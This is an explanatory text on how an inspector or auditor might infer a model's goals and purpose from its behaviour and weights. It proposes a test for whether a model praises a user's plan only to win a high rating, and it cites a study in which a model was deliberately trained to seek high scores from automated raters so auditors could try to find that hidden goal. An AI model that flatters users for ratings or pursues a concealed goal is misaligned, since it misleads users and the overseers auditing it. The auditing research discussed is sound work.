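Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation fails to identify the model's purpose. The anti-rational explanation adds only two reversals to the rational one, so it is almost as simple. The indifferent explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Many people might find it most plausible that the model wants to help the user but misjudges what would help. This explanation requires both a goal and an account of the model's mistakes, so it is likely to be more complicated than the other three.

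An inspector with access to a model's weights has more evidence than its behaviour alone provides. Suppose the network estimates how pleased the user will be with each possible reply, then picks the reply with the highest estimate. If the inspector manually raises the estimate for criticising the user's plan and the model then criticises it, this is strong evidence against the explanation that the model follows a fixed rule regardless of whether the user is pleased, because such a rule would ignore the estimate.

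The anti-rational explanation is harder to rule out. The inspector can say that the network maximises a reward, or reverse the reward's sign and say that the network always chooses what it dislikes. The arithmetic fits both descriptions, just as the same gate can be read as AND or OR. One solution is to define a goal as the outcome that a system's actions tend towards. If an agent reliably brings about what it supposedly dislikes, that outcome is then its goal. This definition is enough for an auditor who wants to predict what a model will do. It also helps to assume that developers did not build in a goal and a fault that exactly cancel each other out, since they have no reason to do so.

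Neither solution separates goals that lead to the same behaviour in most situations. The model might praise the plan because it wants the user to succeed and expects encouragement to help, or because it wants a high rating. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of intention in 2024 that suggests a test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed. An auditor could tell the model that the user has already given it the highest rating and cannot change it. If the model then criticises the plan, the rating was probably one of its reasons for praising it.

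The test works only if the model believes what the auditor tells it and adapts its behavior. If the model keeps praising the plan, it may have a different goal, it may not believe the auditor, or it may praise plans out of habit. Internal evidence could help distinguish these explanations, for example by showing whether the network's estimate of its rating changed when it received the information. The test also requires the auditor to have considered ratings as a possible goal.

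Even a firm conclusion about a model's goal would not establish its purpose. Marks and colleagues trained a model that sought high scores from automated raters, and they gave it this goal only to see whether auditors would discover it.

### Two files on an inspector's desk

Suppose an inspector receives the weight files for the tumour network and the open language model, along with the code needed to run them, but no names, documents or earlier versions. The inspector may read the weights, run the models and use any public data.

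| | Tumour network | Open language model |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes in and returns | An image, and a number between 0 and 1 | Text, and more text |
| What tests could show | It gives higher scores to scans with tumours | It can answer questions, write code, rank CVs and much else |
| What the inspector could justifiably say about its purpose | It was very probably made to detect tumours, or something that usually accompanies them | It was probably made to follow people's instructions on many subjects |
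| What would remain open | Whether it is for treating patients, for research or for checking computer chips | Whether it is for homework, emails, hiring or no particular task |

The conclusion about the tumour network depends on background knowledge as well as on the file. Someone who had never heard of tumours would learn from the test results only that the scores go up when certain shapes appear in certain images.

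Further tests might show that the network reacts to the mark left by the cancer ward's scanner. The inspector could cover the mark on some scans and see the scores fall. But the inspector can call this a defect only by assuming that the network is meant to find tumours. If its makers had wanted to sort a mixed archive by scanner, the network would be right to react to the mark, and its response to tumours would be accidental.

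The inspector could say more about what the language model's developers didn't want. If the model refuses to explain how to build a bomb but readily helps with essays, its developers probably trained it to refuse, and few developers would train a model to refuse a use they intended. Its polite answers to questions would suggest that they expected people to talk to it.

Inspecting the weights cannot distinguish a homework helper from a program that ranks job applicants if both contain the same weight file. If the hiring company had fine-tuned its copy only on CVs, an inspector could look for traces of that training by comparing the copy with the original model, and finding them would be good reason to suspect that the copy was used for hiring. But the same traces would appear in a copy that a researcher had fine-tuned on the same CVs to study discrimination.
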